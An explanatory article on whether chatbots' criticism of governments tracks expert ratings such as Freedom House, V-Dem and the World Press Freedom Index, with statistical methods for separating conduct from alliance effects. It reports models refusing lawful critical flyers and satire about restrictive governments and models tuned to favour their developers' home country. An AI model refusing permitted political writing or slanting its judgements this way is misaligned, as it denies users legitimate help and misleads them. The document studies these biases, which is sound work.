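# Chatbot criticism of governments compared with expert ratings of state conduct

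## What does it mean to compare a chatbot's criticism with a government's record?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. People often complain that chatbots criticize the governments of Russia, Iran and China more harshly than those of the United States and its partners. A common reply is that those governments behave worse, and that anyone can check this against outside ratings. These ratings are published scores of a government's conduct or a country's freedoms, which experts assign or researchers code from reports. Well-known examples are Freedom House, V-Dem and the World Press Freedom Index.

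Suppose a user asks a chatbot about two countries, and it calls the government of A repressive and the government of B flawed but democratic. The difference in how harshly it treats the two governments is a criticism gap, but the answers alone do not show whether the gap is a fault. Suppose the chatbot also rates the countries on a freedom scale from 0 to 100, giving A 30 and B 70. If an all-seeing observer would give the same scores, the chatbot is accurate. If the observer would give both countries 70, the chatbot is biased against A. If the observer would give A only 10, the chatbot is too kind to A, even though A's supporters can still cite the same 40-point gap as proof of hostility.

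Outside observers can see only part of what a government does, so a rating of its conduct is an estimate. Comparing a chatbot's criticism with that conduct therefore requires a rating good enough to use in place of complete knowledge, a clear idea of which chatbot behaviour to measure, and some view of what a fair chatbot would do.

### Three behaviours that people call criticism

A chatbot can give a country a score. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) gave six models the questionnaire behind Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index for each of 180 countries. One question concerns the government's influence over editorial boards. The researchers converted the multiple-choice answers into scores they could compare directly with the index.

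A chatbot can also express a favourable or unfavourable stance towards a government or leader. Sometimes the stance is explicit, as when a user demands a yes or no on whether to support the president. Often it lies in the tone of a longer answer, and someone has to judge it. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), research assistants compared pairs of answers about political leaders and institutions and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government.

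Finally, a chatbot can write a critical text on request, such as a protest flyer or a satirical poem. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of these requests that the chatbot declines or evades. At least on its face, the text expresses the user's opinion of the government, and the chatbot only writes it.

A single model can be more critical of a government in one of these behaviours and less critical in another. The clearest evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board gave ten models the same requests about ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or hardly use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models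 refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the restrictive group and 14% about the permissive group. When the Board asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41% of requests about each group. The opinions they did give were less supportive of the restrictive governments, but the models were also less likely to say that there were good reasons to protest against those governments.

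Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the most extreme case. Whenever it answered whether to support a leader or institution in the restrictive group, it said no, and it nearly always cited human rights. But it refused 30% of requests for critical material about that group and none about the permissive group, and it refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. Testers would have judged the model hostile to these governments from its opinions on support alone and deferential from its responses to flyer requests alone.

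Part of the explanation is that a flyer has practical uses that an opinion does not. Developers' guardrails, the rules and technical safeguards that determine when a model declines a request, can respond to what a text might help someone do. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied requests to ten models, changing one political feature at a time. Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise than requests that only expressed an opinion, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government. Such refusals reflect the potential for collective action and are little evidence of whether the model would describe the government favourably.

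Caution about the user's safety may account for some of the rest. In the Oversight Board's study, among answers that advised against protesting, 57% in the restrictive group mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% in the permissive group. Advice to avoid a demonstration in Riyadh may reflect how police there treat protesters rather than approval of the monarchy. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to why it answered as it did, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

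Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew a similar distinction in a different way in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They gave models matched requests about opposing subjects, mostly from American left-right politics, and scored tone and helpfulness separately. A model that hedges everything can be even in tone but useless to both sides, while one that argues eagerly for whatever the user wants can be helpful to both sides and still slant each answer.

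Commentary often overlooks this distinction. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, combines Waight and colleagues' finding about favourable answers with the Oversight Board's finding about refusals, and treats both as one "bias toward authoritarian governments". The Board's results on support point in the opposite direction. News coverage can leave the same impression. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) opens by reporting that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. This is a real finding about what Claude will write, but it isn't evidence of how Claude would score those countries.

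### Two standards of fairness

The complaint about chatbots and the usual reply to it rest on different ideas of fairness, which is one reason the two sides tend not to address each other's arguments.

Equal treatment means that a chatbot gives the same response to the same request about any government. The natural test is to change only the country's name. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) did this with invented incidents. In one incident, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, and the second country shoots it down, killing the crew. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably, and the researchers then swap the names. Because the events stay the same, a consistent preference for one country cannot come from what that country did in the story.

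Equal treatment doesn't limit how critical a chatbot may be, provided it is equally critical of everyone. Phan and colleagues likewise argue that a strong stance is not in itself a bias. Equal treatment also doesn't limit how often a chatbot may refuse. Two models in the Oversight Board's study had different refusal rates, but both pass when judged by group averages. Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused no requests for a critical flyer or poem, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23% for the permissive group and 24% for the restrictive one.

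Proportionality means that a government with a worse record should get a harsher judgement, and governments with similar records should get similar ones. Loaiza and colleagues illustrate a strict version with a graph that has the experts' score along the bottom and the model's score up the side. If a model agreed perfectly with the experts, every country would fall on the 45-degree line. A model's scores can fall below the line everywhere, which makes it harsh towards all countries alike, or they can rise too slowly, which makes the gap between free and unfree countries smaller than the experts found. A looser version requires only that the model rank countries in the same order as the experts, which it can do even if its scores are far from the line.

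Proportionality seems to be the right standard when a chatbot scores governments, since giving Norway and North Korea the same mark for press freedom would treat them equally but be wrong. When a user asks for help with writing, equal treatment seems more fitting. A limerick about a head of state is lawful satire, and the country's rating has no obvious bearing on whether the chatbot should help write it.

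It is less clear whether to judge a chatbot's stance by equal treatment or by proportionality. Someone who wants equal treatment may hold that a chatbot should give every government the same hearing, or decline to take sides on any of them. Someone who wants proportionality will reply that it is a distortion to give the same verdict on a government that jails its opponents and one that does not. Even the test with exchanged names is disputable, because a country's history of false denials might be a good reason to doubt its account of a new incident. A chatbot could also apply the same criteria to every government and reach very different verdicts. Whether that is equal treatment depends on whether the term refers to the criteria or the verdicts.

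### How a model comes to favour or disfavour a government

Before a model can chat, it learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of writing, much of it from the web and some of it shaped by governments. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for long overlaps with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found them in 1.64% of all documents and in roughly 3% to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. After they trained a small open model further on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The share of state media can be larger in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, reports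 a share of up to 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. Loaiza and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that press freedom also affects what models learn. Journalists in free countries publish a great deal about the failings of their own institutions, while censors elsewhere suppress such reports, so a model could learn too dark a picture of the free countries.

After this first stage, developers tune the model with examples and feedback so that it answers questions and declines certain requests. Bladon and Bent compared seven models before and after this tuning. In six of them, the model's view of China shifted as one would expect from the developer's home country, towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. The largest shift was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which went from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. However, six out of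 seven could be chance, the models were small, and only Qwen, of the four Chinese models, ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent also grant that an untuned model may have leanings that forced choices don't reveal. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of American party politics in a Llama 3.1 model, supports that doubt, since it describes tuning that produces neutral answers but leaves a partisan structure intact underneath. The law can also affect tuning. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between the biases that models inherit from society and the restrictions that the Chinese state requires companies to impose.

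The language of the question can then affect which parts of its training the model draws on. In 75.3% of the comparisons by Waight and colleagues, the research assistants judged the answer to a question in Chinese more favourable to China than the answer to the same question in English. The three influences are difficult to separate from outside. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects a model's training data, supported languages and moderation policies all at once.

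Knowing where a chatbot's answer came from does not settle whether the answer is right. A model may learn falsehoods from a censored press or facts from careful human-rights reporting. The training text can also include the ratings and their sources, which makes the comparison circular if a model's answer matches a rating because the model has learned to repeat it.

### The two questions

The comparison raises two questions. The first is whether a chatbot criticises governments with worse ratings more harshly, and treats governments with similar ratings similarly regardless of their relations with the United States. The second is whether the ratings can serve as a neutral baseline. Critics allege that they have a slant, meaning that they systematically err in favour of Western states and American allies.

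Most published studies answer only part of the first question. Loaiza and colleagues compare scores with a single index and do not test whether alliances have an effect. Waight and colleagues use the same index across 37 countries to predict how much more favourable a model is in a country's own language than in English, not how harsh it is overall. The Oversight Board used Freedom House's ratings to help sort ten places into two groups, so its averages cannot show whether refusals rise step by step as ratings fall. Bladon and Bent use no rating because their incidents are fictional.

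## What do the ratings of governments measure, and how are they made?

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* rates political rights and civil liberties, V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) rates democratic institutions, and the World Press Freedom Index rates the conditions in which journalists work. All three depend on human judgement, but their publishers collect and combine the judgements in different ways, which can change how a country is rated. For example, Freedom House rates India as partly free, while V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy.

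### Freedom in the World

Freedom House, a Washington organisation that promotes democracy, publishes the rating every year. The 2026 edition covers 195 countries and 13 territories during 2025. Under its methodology, analysts answer 25 questions about each place and award 0 to 4 points for each answer (Freedom House, 2026). Ten questions, worth up to 40 points in total, concern political rights, such as fair elections, party competition and safeguards against corruption. The other fifteen, worth up to 60, concern civil liberties, including free expression, the right to organise, the courts and personal autonomy.

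For an additional question, analysts subtract up to four points if a government or occupying power is deliberately changing the ethnic composition of a place to destroy a culture or to favour another group politically. This is how China can have a political rights score of −2.

Each question comes with prompts. The question on free and independent media has a dozen, covering matters such as censorship, self-censorship, libel laws and improper control by private owners. Analysts do not have to consider every prompt, and they use judgement rather than a formula to decide whether a country's media deserve a 1 or a 2.

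Several people check that judgement. For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted reports and scores using news articles, academic work, reports from non-governmental organisations, personal contacts and on-the-ground research. They defended their scores at regional review meetings with Freedom House staff and a panel drawn from 28 outside advisers. The staff make the final decision. Freedom House concedes that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

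Analysts start from the previous year's score and usually change it only when something has happened to justify it. This keeps scores steady, but it could also let an old misjudgement persist for years.

Freedom House uses a second calculation to label countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free, giving political rights and civil liberties equal weight. It converts a country's total for each into a grade from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free) and averages the two grades. A country with an average of up to 2.5 is Free, one with 3 to 5 is Partly Free, and one with 5.5 or more is Not Free.

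The conversion can give countries with identical totals different labels. Turkey and Pakistan both have 32 points, but Turkey is Not Free and Pakistan is Partly Free. Turkey has 16 points for political rights and 16 for civil liberties, which become grades of 5 and 6. Pakistan has 12 and 20, which both become a 5. One more point for civil liberties would make Turkey Partly Free. The totals are therefore safer than the labels for a comparison with chatbots.

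### V-Dem

V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on a much larger group of people. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts help to measure over 600 attributes of democracy. Of these experts, 61% were born or live in the main country they assess, and 77% have a doctorate. They answer separately and a statistical model combines their answers, whereas Freedom House brings its experts together to agree on a score.

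One question is whether the government tries to censor the press and broadcasters. Experts choose from five ordered answers, numbered 0 to 4. A 0 means censorship is direct and routine, a 2 means it is limited to especially sensitive subjects, and a 4 means the government rarely attempts it. The numbers only rank the answers, so the step from 0 to 1 may differ in size from the step from 3 to 4.

Two experts may know the same facts and still choose different answers, because one of them has a lower bar for calling censorship "routine". A simple average would mix such differences in strictness with differences between countries. V-Dem's model tries to separate them. In simplified form, it assumes that

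P(answer is k or lower) = Φ(τₖ − βz)

Here z is the country's true freedom from censorship, which nobody observes directly. The threshold τₖ is the point at which this expert moves from answer k to the next one up, and β measures how reliably the expert's answers follow the facts. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. A strict expert has high thresholds, so a country needs a higher z to get a good answer from them.

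Suppose four experts give a country a 2 and a fifth gives it a 1. V-Dem also asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries, and some experts rate several real ones. If the fifth expert is harsher than colleagues there too, the model infers that this expert has higher thresholds for each score and treats the 1 as roughly equivalent to the others' 2. If the expert normally agrees with the others, the model treats the 1 as real disagreement, which lowers the estimate and widens the uncertainty around it. The model can adjust for a strict or lenient individual in this way, but it can't detect an error that all the experts share.

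The result is a range of plausible values for z, and V-Dem publishes a central estimate with an interval around it. It combines many of these estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. For example, according to Nord and colleagues, the indicator for government censorship efforts was among the three US indicators of free expression that worsened fastest. Together with related indicators, it lowered the country's freedom of expression index from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025.

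That index is one of five components of the Electoral Democracy Index, along with freedom of association, clean elections, the power of elected officials and the right to vote. The American score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.84 to 0.74 between 2024 and 2025. It might have changed more in an election year, since experts reassess most questions about election quality only when a country holds an election.

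V-Dem's best-known number, the Liberal Democracy Index, adds a liberal component, which covers checks on the executive by the legislature and courts, the rule of law and civil liberties. With E for electoral democracy and L for the liberal component, the formula is

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

For the United States, E is 0.74 and L is 0.75. The formula gives 0.575 from these rounded figures, and V-Dem's published score is 0.57. Half of the weight is on the product of the two parts, so good courts cannot fully make up for bad elections, or the other way round. Countries that are mediocre on both parts get a low score.

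V-Dem also sorts countries into four classes, called Regimes of the World. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose both their chief executive and their legislature in multi-party elections. An electoral autocracy holds such elections but lacks the freedoms that would make them meaningful and fair. Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) describes an electoral democracy as having free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy as also having individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and legislative and judicial limits on the executive. A democracy must score above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index, and a liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 on the liberal component, among other conditions. The United States, at 0.75, is no longer classed as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years.

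In a commentary published with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between these classes arbitrary, because the underlying scores are continuous. For example, Benin scores 0.49 on the Electoral Democracy Index and Fiji scores 0.51, each with an uncertainty of about 0.06, so their scores are practically the same even though they fall on opposite sides of a breakpoint.

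The four investigators also complain that the main report pays too little attention to uncertainty. They note that the Liberal Democracy Index had no statistically significant change in 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. A researcher who compares a chatbot's answers with small yearly changes in the index would mostly be studying noise.

### The World Press Freedom Index

Reporters Without Borders, a Paris organisation that defends journalists, scores press freedom in 180 countries and territories from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more freedom. To produce the scores, it counts abuses against journalists and media outlets in connection with their work, such as killings and imprisonment, and sends a questionnaire to press-freedom specialists, including journalists, academics and human-rights defenders. Loaiza and colleagues gave this questionnaire to chatbots.

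The organisation groups the evidence under five headings: politics, law, economics, society and culture, and safety. It scores each heading from 0 to 100 and averages the five for the overall score. The count of abuses affects the safety score, so a country with no journalists in prison can still do badly if its laws are restrictive or if a few owners close to the government control its newspapers.

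A count alone would be misleading. Where censors have already closed every independent newspaper, the police have few reporters left to arrest, and the number of arrests may be lower than in a country with a lively press under pressure. The questionnaire is meant to capture that kind of control, but it reintroduces the judgement that a count avoids.

The index is also narrower than the other two, so it is a good comparison for a chatbot's answer about press freedom but a poor one for an answer about torture or rigged elections.

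### The 2026 scores compared

The table shows the two broader ratings, with figures from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* page and from Nord and colleagues. The number after ± is the standard deviation that V-Dem reports as a measure of uncertainty.

| Country | Freedom House total (of 100) | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Freedom House status | V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | V-Dem rank (of 179) |
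|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 93 | 38 | 55 | Free | 0.70 ± 0.052 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 92 | 39 | 53 | Free | 0.69 ± 0.054 | 30 |
| United States | 81 | 32 | 49 | Free | 0.57 ± 0.054 | 51 |
| Israel | 73 | 34 | 39 | Free | 0.59 ± 0.056 | 48 |
| India | 62 | 31 | 31 | Partly Free | 0.26 ± 0.034 | 105 |
| Turkey | 32 | 16 | 16 | Not Free | 0.11 ± 0.020 | 140 |
| Egypt | 18 | 6 | 12 | Not Free | 0.12 ± 0.018 | 136 |
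| Russia | 12 | 4 | 8 | Not Free | 0.06 ± 0.011 | 162 |
| Iran | 10 | 4 | 6 | Not Free | 0.10 ± 0.018 | 142 |
| China | 9 | −2 | 11 | Not Free | 0.04 ± 0.011 | 171 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 1 | 8 | Not Free | 0.05 ± 0.013 | 167 |

The countries rank in almost the same order in both ratings. Taiwan and the United Kingdom come first, Israel and the United States follow, India is in the middle, and the other six are far below. The two ratings differ on the order of the United States and Israel, Turkey and Egypt, and Russia and Iran, which are neighbouring pairs. In the first two pairs, the gap between the countries' V-Dem scores is well within the margin of uncertainty. A chatbot that ranked these countries in roughly this order would agree with both ratings.

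The agreement between Freedom House's and V-Dem's ratings would be stronger evidence that they are accurate if the two publishers had used separate sources. Freedom House's analysts read news and human-rights reports, and V-Dem's experts presumably read many of the same ones. Agreement also can't rule out a slant that both sets of ratings share.

The distances between countries depend much more on the choice of rating. India has 62% of the available points from Freedom House but 0.26 from V-Dem. Part of the gap comes from how V-Dem combines its scores. India has 0.38 for electoral democracy and 0.58 for the liberal component, which would average 0.48. But the two publishers also disagree about the facts. Freedom House gives India 31 of 40 points for political rights, while its 0.38 for electoral democracy from V-Dem is below V-Dem's threshold for a democracy. The Wire's *India Remains an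 Electoral Autocracy, Slips Five Places on Liberal Democracy Index* reports V-Dem's classification. A chatbot that called India a flawed democracy would roughly agree with Freedom House and disagree with V-Dem.

The ratings also disagree about how much the United States changed. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports a loss of 3 points in a year, which it attributes to dysfunction in Congress, growing executive dominance, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. The V-Dem Institute reports that the country's score on its index fell by 24% and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. Both publishers were describing much the same events, so differences in method probably explain much of the contrast. Freedom House's analysts start from last year's score and can move each question by only a few points, whereas V-Dem's formula multiplies scores, so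 the effects of a weak legislature and reduced freedom of expression compound. A chatbot would match Freedom House's rating if its view of the US government hardly changed in 2025, or V-Dem's if it became much more critical.

Several American partners score as low as the governments that Washington treats as adversaries. Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 9 points, the same as China and slightly fewer than Iran or Russia. Bahrain ties with Russia on both ratings, with 12 points from Freedom House and 0.06 from V-Dem. Freedom House gives Egypt and the United Arab Emirates 18 points each and Qatar 25. That puts the Emirates and Qatar clearly above Iran, whereas V-Dem puts both below it, along with Saudi Arabia and Bahrain.

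The ratings of domestic freedom therefore support milder criticism of the British government than of the Russian government, regardless of either country's relations with the United States, but they don't support milder criticism of the Saudi government than of the Chinese government.

### What a domestic score can miss

A low score does not always mean that the government is to blame. Freedom House says that it assesses the freedoms people actually enjoy, rather than "governments or government performance per se", and that armed groups can reduce these freedoms too. Burkina Faso's score fell by 5 points in 2025. State forces and allied militias had carried out mass killings of Fulani civilians, but Islamist insurgents had also attacked people of other faiths and imposed their own religious practices. Haiti and Cambodia both score 22 points, although criminal violence has helped to delay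 elections in Haiti, while in Cambodia an established government excludes its opponents. A chatbot that criticised the two governments equally would match the ratings but might be unfair to Haiti's government.

The scale also captures less detail near the bottom, because countries that already have 0 on many questions have few points left to lose. Freedom House reports that Russia and China took further steps against dissent in 2025, but their scores did not change. Russia designated media outlets as terrorist organisations for the first time, and China sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to another four years in prison. A chatbot might reasonably become harsher after such events, but comparing its criticism with the yearly score would make the change look unjustified.

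The ratings lag behind events. The 2026 editions describe 2025, so they contain nothing about a crackdown or a free election in 2026. A chatbot with recent training data or access to news may have information about such events. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset each year and corrects earlier scores, so researchers have to state which version they used.

### Conduct abroad

The largest omission from these ratings is what governments do to people in other countries. Freedom House's analysts score conditions and events within a country's borders. None of their 25 questions is about whether the government has invaded a neighbour, armed a militia abroad or secretly helped to overthrow a foreign leader. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index also has only domestic components, and the press index covers conditions for journalism in each place.

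Russia's score, for example, stayed at 12 in 2025, the fourth year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Freedom House calls the invasion a war of aggression, but its account of Russia's record that year cites the prosecution of people at home for antiwar speech and activism. The war affects Ukraine's score more, which is 51. Ukraine cannot safely hold national elections, and its constitution forbids them under martial law. One of the civil liberties questions is also whether war is harming the population. Foreign domination likewise counts against the country that suffers it, under questions about who controls policy and whether outside powers intimidate voters.

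The ratings list occupied territory separately from the country that occupies it. Freedom House gives Israel 73, the West Bank 22 and the Gaza Strip 2, and it gives the Russian-occupied territories of Ukraine −1. V-Dem also lists Gaza and the West Bank apart from Israel. An occupier's conduct in these territories can therefore affect their published scores, but it is not reflected in the scores for Russia or Israel.

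A government can support armed groups abroad without any change in its Freedom House score. Freedom House describes the M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo as backed by Rwanda, and reports killings, sexual assault and forced labour among civilians in the region where they are fighting, but Rwanda's score remained at 21. Iran lost a point after its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. Freedom House attributes the loss to events inside Iran, where the authorities arrested more than 21,000 people and expelled about 1.8 million Afghans. Israel's score did not change.

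None of these scores therefore covers the invasion of Ukraine, for which a chatbot may criticise Russia harshly. Suppose a chatbot criticises Russia much more severely than Saudi Arabia. Freedom House gives Russia 12 points and Saudi Arabia 9, so the domestic ratings do not explain the difference, and a critic might attribute it to Saudi Arabia's friendship with the United States. But the chatbot may be responding to the invasion, and the ratings cannot show whether that response is proportionate. Similarly, the United States' score of 81 does not cover its wars, covert operations or arms sales, so a chatbot that is harsher on the country than this score would suggest is not necessarily biased against it.

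For a fair comparison, the question to the chatbot has to cover the same conduct as the rating. Freedom House and V-Dem can help to check an answer about whether a country's police can arrest people for criticising the president, but not one about whether its government is a threat to peace. These ratings also don't cover Bladon and Bent's invented aircraft incident. A general request to describe or judge a government mixes domestic and foreign conduct, and much of the harshness in the answer may concern events that no domestic rating covers.

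## How can one test whether criticism follows conduct or alliance?

The simplest test is a graph with one point for each country. The horizontal axis shows the country's rating, and the vertical axis shows how harshly a chatbot judges its government, from 0 (no criticism) to 100. If criticism follows conduct, the points slope downwards, because governments with better ratings are criticized less. The best-fitting straight line gives a predicted level of criticism for each rating. A country's residual is the actual level of criticism minus the predicted level, so it is positive when the chatbot is harsher than the rating predicts.

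Suppose the line is 95 − 0.9 × rating. Freedom House gives Iran 10 points and Saudi Arabia 9, so the line predicts criticism of 86 for Iran and about 87 for Saudi Arabia. If the chatbot's actual scores are 90 and 70, the residuals are +4 and −17. Most of the 20-point gap would then come from leniency towards Saudi Arabia rather than hostility to Iran.

Residuals from a single fitted line can understate an alliance effect. The main adversaries of the United States all have low ratings. If a chatbot criticizes them more than their conduct warrants, their points pull the left end of the line upwards. The predicted criticism then includes part of the excess, which makes their residuals too small.

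### Rating and alliance in one equation

Researchers can avoid this by estimating both influences at once:

C = a + bS + gA + error

C is criticism and S is the rating, both from 0 to 100. A is 1 for a US adversary and 0 for any other country. The coefficient a is the predicted criticism of a non-adversary with a rating of zero. The coefficient b is the change in criticism per rating point among countries with the same value of A, and it should be clearly negative if criticism is proportional to conduct. The coefficient g is how much more criticism an adversary gets than a non-adversary with the same rating, so it estimates the alliance effect.

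Criticism can follow both conduct and alliance. With a = 90, b = −0.8 and g = 10, the equation predicts criticism of 92 for Iran and about 25 for the United States, which Freedom House scores at 81. The ratings account for about 57 points of the 67-point gap, and the alliance effect accounts for the other 10.

The equation can separate the effect of conduct from that of alliance only if some adversaries have ratings similar to those of other countries. Russia, Iran and China are all near the bottom of the scale, so they provide no evidence of how a chatbot would treat a free country that opposed Washington. The estimate of g depends heavily on American partners with similarly low ratings, such as Saudi Arabia and Egypt. If a study left them out, being an adversary would be almost the same as having a low rating.

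The coefficient g reflects any difference between adversaries and other countries that the rating leaves out, such as wars abroad, so even a precise estimate of it does not prove political favouritism. Researchers can add further terms for such differences, but only if they have enough countries to estimate them.

### Matched pairs

A simpler design is to choose two countries with nearly the same rating but opposite relations with Washington, and ask a chatbot the same questions about both. Iran and Saudi Arabia are an obvious pair, since neither Freedom House nor V-Dem rates Iran's domestic conduct much worse than Saudi Arabia's. China and Saudi Arabia have closer ratings, as do Russia and Bahrain.

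Comparing a matched pair of countries doesn't assume a linear relationship between ratings and criticism, but one pair is weak evidence. Iran and Saudi Arabia also differ in their recent wars, and Russia and Bahrain differ greatly in size and probably in how much text about them is in a model's training data. Using several pairs is better, but if three pairs all include Saudi Arabia, the result still depends heavily on how the chatbot treats that country.

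*Need or Reputation?* (2026) shows how to combine many pairs. It had models choose between a requester from the Global South and one from the Global North, and examined whether the choices reflected the regional label or just national income. The income analysis covered 107 countries and 285,342 decisions, and predicted each choice from the gap between the two countries' incomes. The intercept is the prediction when that gap is zero, so it showed which requester a model preferred when both countries were equally rich.

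A study of criticism could ask chatbots which of two governments treats its citizens worse, and use the gap in expert ratings in place of the income gap. The intercept would give the chance that a chatbot names the adversary when the ratings are equal, and a chance well above 50% would suggest an alliance effect.

### How an imprecise rating creates a false alliance effect

The equation and the matched pairs both treat the rating as an exact measure of conduct. But ratings contain random errors, which can make an unbiased chatbot's criticism appear to depend on alliance.

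Imagine a chatbot that knows every government's true conduct, T, and always sets its criticism at 100 − T. It ignores alliances completely. Adversaries average 15 for true conduct and allies average 75. The published rating, S, is T plus a random error that averages zero within each group. The rating's reliability within a group is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in conduct:

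reliability = variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of the errors)

If the variance of true conduct is 80 and the variance of the errors is 20, reliability is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8.

Within each group, rating errors spread the ratings out without changing the criticism. If two allies' ratings differ by 10 points, their true conduct differs by only 8 points on average, and so does the chatbot's criticism. The fitted slope is therefore −0.8 instead of −1.

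The errors cancel out in the group averages. Adversaries still have an average rating of 15 and average criticism of 85, while allies have 75 and 25. Both the ratings and the criticism differ by 60 points between the groups. With a slope of −0.8, the ratings explain only 0.8 × 60 = 48 points of the difference in criticism, and the equation assigns the rest to alliance:

g = 60 − 48 = 12

A researcher would conclude that the chatbot criticises adversaries 12 points too harshly, although it is exactly right about every country.

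Comparing an adversary and an ally with equal ratings leads to the same mistake. If both are rated 45, the adversary is far above its group's average of 15, so its rating probably includes some error in its favor. The best estimate of its true conduct is 15 + 0.8 × 30 = 39. The ally is far below its group's average of 75, so its rating is probably too low, and the best estimate of its true conduct is 75 − 0.8 × 30 = 51. The chatbot's criticism averages 61 for the adversary and 49 for the ally, again a difference of 12.

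Adding more countries doesn't help, because it only makes the false estimate of 12 points more precise. The false effect in this example is (1 − reliability) × 60, so it would be 6 points with a reliability of 0.9 and 24 with a reliability of 0.6. This error always makes a chatbot look too harsh on the group with the worse average record. It could also hide a real bias in the other direction, since a chatbot that was 12 points too lenient towards adversaries would appear neutral.

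A reliability of 0.8 is plausible. The six countries with the lowest V-Dem scores in the earlier table (Turkey, Egypt, Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia) score from 0.04 to 0.12, with a variance of about 0.00116. V-Dem's reported uncertainties for them imply an average error variance of about 0.00024, which gives a reliability of roughly 0.79. The calculation is crude, and reliability would be much higher in a group with a wider range of scores, such as all American allies.

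### Correcting for the error

If researchers know the reliability, they can divide the fitted slope by it. In the example, −0.8 ÷ 0.8 = −1. The ratings then explain all 60 points of the gap, and g falls to zero.

When expert ratings are more reliable for some groups of countries than for others, each group needs its own correction. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, examined V-Dem experts' answers to 54 questions about 171 countries. The experts disagreed more about poorer and less democratic countries. The average standard deviation of their answers was around 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark and around 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. But V-Dem's overall index has smaller uncertainties for the least democratic countries, probably because its formula multiplies small numbers together. Researchers therefore need the error estimate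 for the specific score they use.

A second rating can help when the first one's reliability is unknown. Researchers can predict each country's V-Dem score from its Freedom House score and use the prediction in the equation instead of the V-Dem score. This removes the random error only if the two publishers' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful because their sources overlap. A rating from a different kind of source would be more useful. *Using NLP to measure democracy* (2015) describes scores that a computer derived from news articles. Their correlation with Freedom House's ratings was about 0.74 in absolute value. The news-based scores rated Israel lower than another democracy index did, and the author could not tell which was wrong.

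Researchers can also add random error to the ratings and see how the result changes. In the example, doubling the error variance from 20 to 40 would raise the false effect from 12 to 20 points. By repeating this with different amounts of added error, they can estimate what g would be with no error.

The safest approach is to compare groups with similar average conduct. The Gulf monarchies, unlike American allies as a whole, have an average rating close to that of Russia, Iran and China. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the group averages differ by 5 points, rating error would create a false effect of alliance of only 1 point. Researchers should define the comparison group by something other than the rating, such as region or type of government. If they choose the allies with the lowest ratings, they will include some whose ratings are low because of error.

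All of these methods deal with random error, and none of them would correct a rating that systematically marks down American adversaries.

### Other choices that can change the result

Sorting countries into two groups has a similar effect to random error. A study that divides countries into free and unfree treats Turkey, with 32 points from Freedom House, the same as China, with 9. A chatbot that followed the ratings perfectly would criticise China more, and researchers could mistake the difference for an alliance effect. Using the continuous score avoids this problem.

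The yes-or-no adversary mark is also crude, because many governments are neither close to Washington nor hostile to it. Political scientists often estimate each country's position from its votes in the UN General Assembly. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) adds four chatbots to this voting record as if they were member states, and notes that scholars usually interpret the resulting scale as measuring a country's position towards the US-led international order. A test of criticism could use this scale in place of A, and g would then be the extra criticism for each step away from Washington. But a government can buy American weapons and still vote against the United States, so it is worth testing different kinds of relationship separately.

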